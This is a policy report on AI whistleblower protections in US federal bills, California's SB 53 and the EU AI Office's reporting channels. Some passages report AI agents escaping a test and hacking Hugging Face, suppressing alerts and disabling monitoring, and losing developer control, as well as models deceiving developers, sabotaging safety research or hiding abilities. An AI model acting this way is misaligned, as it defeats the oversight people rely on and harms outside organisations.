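Another amendment would cover violations of state AI laws. States have moved faster than Congress, so a company that broke its safety framework might be violating California law but no federal one. Gitau and colleagues would also name state regulators and attorneys general as protected recipients. The bill's phrase "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" might already include them, but workers should not have to risk their jobs on that reading.

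The bill also leaves some outside evaluators unprotected. AI companies sometimes let independent organisations test models under agreements that involve no payment. The testers work for those organisations, so the AI company is not their employer under the bill and could retaliate by ending their access. The proposed amendment would protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. Other proposed changes would protect people who help a whistleblower or refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal.

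Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would double lost pay but does not mention equity, and courts have not settled whether unvested shares count. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, 44% to 57% of it in equity. For a year's lost pay, such an engineer would receive about $1.1 million if a court included equity. If the court excluded it, the award would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000, about what the engineer would have earned that year anyway.

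They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. That would be up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue, far more than the likely award to one engineer. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five in aggravated cases.

Retaliation can also be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused the executive of sex discrimination, which the executive denies. Outsiders cannot tell from the timing who is right. Under a proposed amendment, courts would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, but the employer could rebut this with evidence.

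Gitau and colleagues also want workers to get help before a case ends. They would let workers keep their jobs during litigation if there was reasonable cause to believe the employer had retaliated, and would give foreign workers temporary permission to stay in the country. The airline procedure already lets the Labor Department order reinstatement after a preliminary finding, but that finding can take months, and a worker's visa may run out first. Some judges have also refused to enforce such orders.

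They would also ban contracts that discourage reporting, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. The bill only makes such terms unenforceable against a whistleblower, and an employee who doesn't know this may obey them.

The most contentious proposal would protect some disclosures to the public, such as when danger is imminent or official channels have failed. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that this would be unprecedented in the United States. They would exclude classified information, but unclassified details of how to defeat a safeguard could also help an attacker. A safer rule might protect a public warning that a safeguard is missing but not a description of how to exploit the gap.

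### Objections to the bill

The bill may be too broad. It applies to almost any business that pays a worker, and an "AI violation" includes any breach of federal law related to the use of AI. An overtime dispute could qualify if the employer used AI to calculate the hours. Ordinary employment claims might then leave investigators less time for warnings about dangerous models. Limiting the definition to breaches of laws on safety, security and fraud would reduce this risk, but some workers with legitimate complaints would lose protection.

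Protection can also encourage weak reports. In the laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, protecting reporters from dismissal greatly increased reports of misconduct that had not happened. The experiment had no equivalent of the bill's reasonable-belief standard, which would deny protection to a worker who invented a danger.

The existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. The AI bill would also protect reports of dangers that break no law, but only if the worker's act was "lawful". If a worker reported such a danger by giving an official the company's test results, the company could argue that this disclosed a trade secret without immunity and was therefore not lawful. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports that the bill protects.

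In December 2025, a coalition strongly backed the bill in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), but said that whistleblower protections must never be traded for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that a June 2026 House draft, the Great American AI Act, would combine the two by establishing whistleblower protections and blocking state laws on model development for three years.

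That trade could help or hurt a worker who reports that a company broke its safety framework. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that grew out of the House draft, would require companies to write plans for managing severe risks, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If it also required companies to follow those plans, breaking one would violate federal law, and a worker could report the breach under Grassley's bill without having to argue that it was dangerous. If it did not, the worker might lose a state-law violation as grounds for a report, with no federal violation to replace it.

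### Progress in Congress

The Senate has not passed Grassley's bill. It went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee, and 22 groups sent the committee's chairman a letter supporting it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But in July a vote to begin debating the defence bill failed for unrelated reasons, including Democratic concerns about military action involving Iran.

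In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that objections stopped several other bills around that time. The whistleblower bill was still pending in early November. In the House, one of the lawmakers who wrote the AI package hoped to combine its parts for a possible vote in December.

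Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, after the election results described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley is a Republican, but the bill's Democratic co-sponsors could reintroduce it.

### The test report at OSHA and under the bill

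The evaluator could meet every condition for a formal OSHA complaint and still get no inspection, because workplace safety law covers hazards to workers on the job. A model released to the public without a safeguard is not ordinarily such a hazard.

| | Formal OSHA complaint | Informal OSHA complaint | Retaliation claim under the AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can file | Current employee or representative | Anyone | Current or former employee or contractor |
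| Form | Written and signed | Any | Spoken or written, under OSHA's usual practice |
| Does the employer learn the name? | Not if the filer asks OSHA to withhold it | Not if the filer asks OSHA to withhold it | Yes |
| Usual response | Inspection, if there are reasonable grounds | Inquiry to the employer | Investigation of the punishment |
| Could it make the company restore the safeguard? | No, unless workers are in danger | No, unless workers are in danger | No |

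Under the AI bill, the evaluator could take the test report to a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress without knowing who had ordered the release. The two internal messages would help show that the company knew about the missing safeguard, but they might not show a substantial and specific danger, since a company can break its own framework without putting anyone at much risk. The evaluator would have a much stronger basis for a reasonable belief in such a danger if the test results showed the model carrying out a realistic attack that the safeguard should have stopped.

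The company might reply that it had reviewed the matter and found that its framework did not require the safeguard. Under the bill's current wording, it could call that review an appropriate response. The evaluator would then have to explain why it was reasonable to think the review was inadequate, perhaps because nobody had repeated the failed test.

If the company dismissed the evaluator three weeks after the report, the timing would help to show retaliation. But if the evaluator first appealed inside the company and the appeal took four months, the 90-day deadline for a Labor Department complaint would probably have passed. The evaluator could then no longer sue, even though the time limit for a lawsuit would have more than five years left.

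## California's frontier AI law and the reports it allows

California has already enacted some of what the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act proposes, and its law also names offices to receive reports. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the law, SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Since January 2026, it has applied to frontier developers, which are companies that train general-purpose AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million are classed as large frontier developers and must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

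The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) screens reports through its definitions. Reporters have to work out whether an event is a "critical safety incident", whether a danger is a "catastrophic risk", and whether their own job makes them a "covered employee". The bill does not require them to swear an oath, supply documents or name a guilty manager. Misjudging a definition can leave a reporter without protection from dismissal, although it rarely stops the state from acting on the information.

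### Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services

Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The report has four parts:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

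Giving the reasons is the hard part, because the definition is narrow. An incident qualifies only if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke the deception.

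Deception is the only category that covers an event before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a leading model's weights but had not yet used them, the theft would not qualify. Lawmakers removed a requirement to report such thefts when they caused no physical harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

OES must review the reports that developers submit, but it can choose whether to review those from the public, even when they include all four items. *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, in Today's General Counsel, noted that OES at first offered only interim contact details. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page now links to an online portal where the public and developers can submit reports confidentially. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports.

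Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15-day limit could leave an employee who acts quickly unprotected. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and injures someone, the danger then passes, and an engineer outside the safety team tells OES two days later. The company still has 13 days to report, so it has not yet broken the reporting rule, and the engineer cannot claim protection for exposing a breach. Once the deadline passes, the engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company did not report.

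The engineer may not know whether the company reported the incident, because company reports are confidential too. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an assessment by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that this gives a company a reason to tell its staff when it has reported an incident.

### Reports of danger and reports of lawbreaking

Covered employees can also warn of harm that has not happened yet. They can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" if it stems from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Outside the company, they can report it to the Attorney General or a federal authority. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, whom the federal bill would expressly include.

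Any employee can report a violation of law to a government agency under California's general whistleblower statute. SB 53 makes that statute much more useful for AI by prohibiting large developers from breaking their own safety frameworks or making materially misleading statements about following them.

| | Incident report | Report of a catastrophic danger | Report of a violation of law |
|---|---|---|---|
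| Who can make it | Anyone | Covered employees | Any employee |
| Where it goes outside the company | OES | Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency |
| Must harm have happened already? | Yes, except for some deception by a model | No | No |
| Protection from retaliation | Only if it also fits another column | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe |

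An employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a company skipped a safeguard in its framework can report it before the model harms anyone, and doesn't have to predict how many people the model would harm. San Francisco Public Press is too pessimistic in describing the law as protecting employees only after someone has been hurt, or if they correctly predict a catastrophe.

A more serious problem is that, when a danger breaks no law, an employee could make a fully protected report to an office that can do nothing about it. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

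Companies must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. But according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, they do not have to update an assessment when they discover a new risk, or act on a risk that is likely to cause harm. That leaves it to covered employees to warn the state about these risks.

### Who counts as a covered employee

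A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI finds this unclear. The definition could include everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights, or it might include only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually decide, but until then an engineer who notices a danger can't be sure of being covered.

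Early versions of the bill avoided this problem. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version that protected employees and contractors, and some drafts also covered board members. Lawmakers narrowed the protected group in early September 2025, a few weeks before Newsom signed the bill. Wiener later told San Francisco Public Press that the details of the late amendments were hard to recall.

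Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the change. AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and Gandhi thought that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly. LawAI adds that reports should be better informed under the change, because the people responsible for preventing incidents are probably best placed to judge the risks.

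This argument is good when judging the danger takes expertise, such as deciding whether a model's chemistry advice would help someone make a weapon. It is weaker when the important fact is that a manager cancelled a test, because an assistant copied on the email could report that just as well. A job description also doesn't indicate how strong someone's evidence is, so SB 53 leaves out a contractor who can document a catastrophe while protecting a safety researcher with thin but reasonable grounds for fearing one.

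Lawmakers could have addressed the concern about trade secrets without excluding contractors. SB 53 already limits the outside recipients of these reports to government authorities and exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Protecting contractors on the same terms would not have given anyone a right to publish company secrets.

A small protected group also makes sources easier to identify. If 15 people at a company are clearly covered, and the state asks about a test that five of them worked on, the company can narrow its suspicion to those five.

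The exclusion of contractors matters because AI companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Some might persuade a court that they are employees, particularly if they work full-time for one company on a long contract. Contractors can still give the Attorney General information, and the state can investigate it, but SB 53 offers them no remedy if the company ends their contract in response.

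### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting losses in the value of shares. The model must also be doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
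- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a biologist employed to test for weapons risks finds that a released model gives expert-level instructions for making a dangerous virus, with crucial steps that appear in no public source. The company refuses to withdraw the model, and the biologist calls the Attorney General. The law would probably protect the biologist for making this report. The biologist's job is to assess this kind of risk, the model gives the kind of help the law describes, and one release of the virus could kill far more than 50 people. The protection would apply even if the company had broken no law, and even if later tests showed the instructions did not work.

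Another covered employee finds that a model reliably helps criminal gangs break into hospitals' computers. The employee expects dozens of attacks over the next year and estimates that delayed treatment will kill 200 people, but no more than ten in any one attack. This report would fail because human criminals direct the attacks and the deaths arise from separate incidents. LawAI identifies both reasons as weaknesses in the definition. The law would protect the employee only for reporting a legal violation, such as the company breaking a promise in its framework.

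The threshold depends more on the size of a possible disaster than on the expected harm. A flaw that is certain to seriously injure 40 people cannot qualify. The law sets no minimum probability, so a flaw with a 2% chance of seriously injuring 1,000 people could qualify if a court considered 2% a material risk, even though the expected number of injuries is only 20.

Employees need only reasonable cause to believe such a prediction, although Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told San Francisco Public Press that they would need a crystal ball to prove it. They must still form some view of the number of casualties, and LawAI worries that the difficulty of doing this for a new technology will discourage reports. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting reports of dangers to public safety however the harm might come about, which would remove the list of qualifying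 model behaviours.

The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, as well as information that is publicly available in a similar form. Tech Policy Press's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects to the federal exclusion because nuclear weapons tests in Nevada were lawful and still killed people.

The report about hospitals would be more likely to qualify for protection in New York. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, relies on an existing whistleblower law that protects contractors as well as employees. That law covers any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", including serious harm to one person. However, workers must generally try to alert a supervisor before they go to a public body, unless, for example, the danger is imminent or they reasonably fear that the supervisor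 would destroy evidence. Illinois has a similar standard in its general whistleblower law, which covers employees' good-faith reports to government agencies. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could find a missing safeguard even if no insider reported it.

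### How the Attorney General takes reports

SB 53 lets covered employees use a hotline that the Attorney General already ran for reports of corporate lawbreaking in any industry. A workplace notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations gives the telephone number, and 211 LA's *Agency profile* lists the same number as the Attorney General's statewide intake line. The office's listed hours are 9am to noon and 1pm to 4pm on weekdays.

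People can also use the Attorney General's general complaint page. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office asked anyone with information about OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents, or similar risks, to report it there. The office's *Consumer Protection* page also sends victims of price gouging after winter storms there. The office does not appear to have a separate form for SB 53 reports.

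The first person to read a warning about an AI model may therefore be someone who mostly handles ordinary consumer complaints. A caller could make a wrong referral less likely by naming SB 53 and the part of the framework the company allegedly violated. Before the bill passed, LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) had recommended a designated state hotline or office for AI whistleblowers.

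LawAI also criticises SB 53 for guaranteeing neither anonymity nor confidentiality to people who report to the Attorney General, but this is partly wrong about confidentiality. California's *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires the state to keep what a caller discloses to the hotline confidential during the initial review, including the caller's identity and employer. The section doesn't guarantee confidentiality after that review, and it may not protect people who use the complaint page instead of the hotline.

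The hotline law does not require callers to give their names, but it provides no way for staff to question an anonymous caller later. CalPrivacy had the same difficulty with anonymous complaints.

Neither law sets a deadline for the Attorney General to acknowledge a report or explain what happened to it. Ganz and Koch consider this a serious omission because they believe the expectation that nobody will act is the main deterrent to potential whistleblowers.

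From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of reports from covered employees, with identifying details removed. The summary has to include only reports the office has reviewed. It does not have to include violations reported by employees who aren't covered, or the total number of reports received. OES must publish a similar summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

A low number of reports in the first summary would be hard to interpret. Companies might be behaving well, or employees might not know about or trust the hotline. Separate counts of reports received, reviewed and referred would at least show whether the state was dropping any after receiving them.

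### The Midas Project's allegation

The law's first public dispute began when the Midas Project, which is outside the industry, challenged OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Sam Altman had described the model as the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The dispute concerns safeguards meant to stop a model from acting against its developer, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

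OpenAI argued that the framework did not require the safeguards because the model could not work autonomously for long periods. It set out this interpretation in a safety report released with the model. According to Nolan, the company relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts to conclude that the model lacked this ability, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

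The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. If a court decided that OpenAI's framework did require the safeguards, the company's honest belief that it did not might reduce the penalty for noncompliance but would not obviously prevent one.

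The Attorney General's office would not confirm an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release has become public.

The Midas Project could not make its case through the OES portal, because releasing a model without a safeguard is not a critical safety incident. SB 53 gives outsiders no dedicated way to report that a developer has broken its framework, although they can use the Attorney General's general complaint page. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and SB 53 does not require the office to explain a decision not to sue. An outside group with a strong argument therefore has less power than someone who files a valid complaint with the Federal Election Commission, because that person can go to court if the agency dismisses the complaint.

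OpenAI's indirect tests of autonomy are hard to assess from a published summary. An employee who had seen the full results might have settled some of the factual dispute by telling the state whether they supported the company's conclusion.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives two legal grounds for the suit: the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a community. Press accounts of the suit mention no claim under SB 53.

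The definitions in SB 53 may be part of the reason. The state says about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, but nobody is known to have been injured. A loss of control that injured nobody would count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The older laws have no casualty threshold. Under them, Bonta needs to prove that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, or that it created a public nuisance.

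IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. The state's request for an order changing how OpenAI tests its models could matter much more than the penalties.

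Most of the evidence described in the press comes from OpenAI. The company announced the Hugging Face attack in July and told the Attorney General's office about at least 80 losses of control. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites both OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its later research report on the difficulty of supervising more capable models.

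No press account credits an employee's report with starting or supporting the case. The Attorney General had publicly asked for information in October, so the state may have received tips it has not mentioned. Accounts from people with inside knowledge did reach state officials indirectly. In August, the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from a group of state attorneys general, quoted what appear to be press reports citing four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices. The four described employees struggling to keep up with the data from several evaluations running at once. If any of the four were employees, SB 53 did not protect what they told reporters.

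An insider could still help the state by telling investigators which records to demand. The state's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

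Internal messages could also be evidence of what OpenAI knew. The state alleges that the company chose to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A warning from an engineer before July would support that allegation, while records of a careful review that missed the flaws would weaken it. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

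### The test report in California

SB 53 fits the test report better than any of the laws in the earlier cases do. If the company is a large frontier developer, it violates state law by leaving out a safeguard that its published framework requires. The evaluator can report the violation to the Attorney General without swearing an oath, naming whoever ordered the release, or estimating how many people the model might kill. But small changes to the facts make a large difference.

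| Version of the test report | Is the evaluator protected? | Could the state penalise the release under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee reports a safeguard missing from a large developer's model | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe | Yes |
| The evaluator is a contractor | No, unless a court treats the evaluator as an employee | Yes |
| The framework's wording is ambiguous | Yes, if the evaluator's reading is reasonable | Only if a court agrees with that reading |
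| Only an unpublished internal policy requires the safeguard | Probably only if the danger is catastrophic | Probably not |
| The company's revenue is below $500 million | Probably only if the danger is catastrophic | Probably not |

The evaluator might not know whether the company is large enough, or has used enough computing power, for the framework to be binding. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI as a company publicly known to be a large frontier developer. A company's statement that it publishes its framework to comply with SB 53 would suggest that the framework is binding.

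The company could also argue that the missing safeguard falls outside the part of its framework that the law makes binding. SB 53 defines a framework as procedures for managing catastrophic risks, and those risks do not include cyberattacks that humans direct. If the safeguard was meant to stop criminals from using the model to launch cyberattacks on hospitals, the company might call it voluntary. The evaluator would have a stronger case if the safeguard was meant to stop the model from attacking computers without human direction.

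The evaluator's report could also be mistaken because of timing. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change, so the company might have dropped the requirement a week before the release and not yet announced it. The report would probably still be protected, because the published framework gave the evaluator reasonable cause to believe that the safeguard was mandatory.

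OES would be the wrong place to start. The evaluator could give a date and a plain description, but could not explain why the release was a critical safety incident, since nobody had been hurt and the model had not deceived anyone. As LawAI notes, employees can report a violation of law to OES as a government agency, so the evaluator would not necessarily lose protection by using the portal. But OES cannot sue a developer for violating its framework, so the report would have to reach the Attorney General to have much effect.

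The evaluator could instead call the hotline, identify the model and the relevant passage of the framework, and describe the two messages without handing over copies. Staff could then protect the evaluator by requesting all of the company's approval records for the release, as the FTC could, rather than those two messages.

If the company dismissed the evaluator in response, SB 53 would offer a quicker remedy than the federal procedure. A court can temporarily order the company to reinstate the evaluator if there is reasonable cause to believe the dismissal was retaliation. The court must consider whether letting the dismissal stand would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force while the company appeals. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the framework, so the evaluator's lawsuit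 would probably worry the company more than the fine.

SB 53's penalties would not by themselves restore a safeguard that a company promised in its framework. The Attorney General could argue that breaking the framework is also an unlawful business practice and ask for a court order under the Unfair Competition Law, as in the suit against OpenAI. The company might then have to add the safeguard or stop offering the model, unless it first amended its framework to remove the promise.

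## The European AI Office's three reporting channels

Unlike California's hotline, the European AI Office lets insiders report anonymously and still answer questions from its staff. The office is part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, and enforces much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It has three separate channels for insiders, the public, and companies that build products on another company's model. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

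The Act has different rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model is trained software that can do many kinds of task, and an AI system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot. Articles 53 to 55 require providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes systemic risks as including large-scale harm and the misuse of models for cyberattacks or for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The test report is about a missing safeguard, and therefore concerns the rules on models.

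### Who can use each channel

The European Commission opened the whistleblower tool in November 2025 to take reports from people "professionally connected" to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and withhold their names. Staff post questions and updates in a secure inbox, which the reporter can open anonymously. At the US Securities and Exchange Commission, an anonymous whistleblower who wants an award needs a lawyer to relay such questions.

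The AI Whistleblower Initiative interprets "professional connection" broadly, including employees, contractors and suppliers inside or outside the EU (*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced*, 2025). But anonymous reporters cannot easily prove where they work without giving up their anonymity. AI Office staff have to judge from the report and the reporter's answers to their questions, so the rule may exclude outsiders who admit they have no professional connection while admitting others who lie about having one.

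The complaint tool is based on Article 85 of the Act, which lets any person or organisation complain if they have grounds to think someone has broken the law. The European Commission requires complainants to identify themselves, give contact details, name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged breach in detail. They don't need to swear an oath or supply documents.

Complainants receive a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the matter is outside its remit. The law, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85*, requires authorities to take complaints "into account", which is much weaker than a duty to decide them. The AI Office promises feedback to anonymous insiders but not to named members of the public, whereas CalPrivacy promises a reasoned reply only to people who give their names and swear to their complaints.

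The third channel is for downstream providers, companies whose AI systems contain another company's model. Under Article 89(2), they can complain that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks for a signed form, sent by email, that explains why the company qualifies. The complaint must be "duly reasoned", which, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu, means giving a contact point for the model's provider, the relevant facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons for alleging a breach. Supporting evidence is optional, but the Commission will not process a form with a mandatory field left blank.

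| | Whistleblower tool | Complaint tool | Downstream channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People professionally connected to a provider | Anyone | Companies building on another company's model |
| Name required | No | Yes | Yes |
| Form | Written report, documents optional | Country and detailed description | Signed form with reasons |
| Covers Articles 53 to 55 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reply promised | Feedback, normally within three months | Notice if outside the office's remit | Notice if ineligible or outside the office's remit |

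A small company may hesitate to sign a complaint against a supplier that could cut off its access to the model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the accused company can obtain access to the file to defend itself. An employee of the small company could try the whistleblower tool instead, since a supplier or business customer arguably has a professional connection to the model's provider.

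### Outsiders who find a dangerous model

The complaint tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties on systemic risk. National regulators cannot act on these breaches instead, because the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

Suppose an academic finds that a public chatbot gives expert help with making a nerve agent, and can reproduce the result. The academic has no professional connection to the company and sells no product built on its model, so they can't use either of the channels that cover Articles 53 to 55. They could use the complaint tool to report the chatbot as a system, but only if it broke a rule on systems. The rules on systems now in force mainly ban certain practices and require companies to disclose when people are dealing with AI.

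The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added one of those bans to the Act. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company can break this ban without intending that use, if the result is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. The academic could therefore file a formal complaint about a missing safeguard against fake nude images, but not about one against chemical weapons.

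The gap also affects watchdogs such as the Midas Project, and authors who believe that a company has no proper copyright policy. Even the victims of an incident may have no formal way to complain. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Those organisations could complain under Article 89(2) only if they built products on one of the models. A researcher who sold a small app built on a model might also qualify, although the app would add nothing to the evidence.

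There are reasons to exclude outsiders. A dangerous answer does not by itself prove a breach, because the Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, not to eliminate them all. Outsiders rarely know what assessments a company has done, and a public form might attract thousands of complaints about chatbots' answers. But staff could check the academic's finding by entering the same prompts, while they would need company records to check an insider's account of a meeting. The office could accept such findings as tips, without promising a reply. It does not need a formal complaint to investigate a model, so it can already act on an ordinary email if someone there reads it and recognises its importance.

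Outsiders also have an indirect route under the Act, through its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give facts and reasons but doesn't have to allege that the company broke the law. An alert therefore suits the nerve agent finding better than any of the complaint forms.

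After an alert, the Commission can evaluate the model and may appoint panel members to do so without a separate selection process. It doesn't have to act, however, and outsiders have no right to an alert or to an answer from the panel. An academic outside the panel would need to interest a member, who would then need to persuade colleagues. A well-known professor could probably do this more easily than a student with the same evidence.

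### The Whistleblower Directive and the AI Office's promises

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards that member states must write into national law. Workers qualify if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information was true when they reported it and fell within the directive's scope. They may go to an authority without first reporting inside the company.

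The directive covers more people than SB 53. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, former staff and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Anonymous reporters keep their protection if the employer later identifies them. Once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, a court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Gitau and colleagues propose a similar presumption for the United States, but it would cover only the first 90 days after a report.

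Member states must also penalise people who knowingly report false information. These penalties discourage false reports much as an oath would, without requiring reporters to swear one, although anyone who lies anonymously may be hard to identify.

The AI Office's whistleblower tool is open to reports of any activity that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, but the directive protects only reports of breaches, including conduct that defeats a rule's purpose. If someone reports a danger that no EU rule addresses, the office may look at the report, but the person may not be protected from dismissal.

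Under the directive, national authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. They must also tell the reporter the final outcome of any investigation. These duties do not bind the AI Office, because the directive defines a "competent authority" as a national one and the office is an EU body. The office has promised to reply to reports made through its whistleblower tool, but the directive does not require it to. Article 6(4) does protect workers who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities, so an employee in Paris cannot legally be dismissed for using the tool.

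The office has set itself similar deadlines. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the office will acknowledge a report within seven working days, decide within fourteen whether the matter falls under its remit, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI calls the office's voluntary commitment to the directive's confidentiality standards unprecedented for an EU body. If the office missed a deadline, a whistleblower living in the EU could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. But the Ombudsman cannot force the office to act and needs to know who is complaining.

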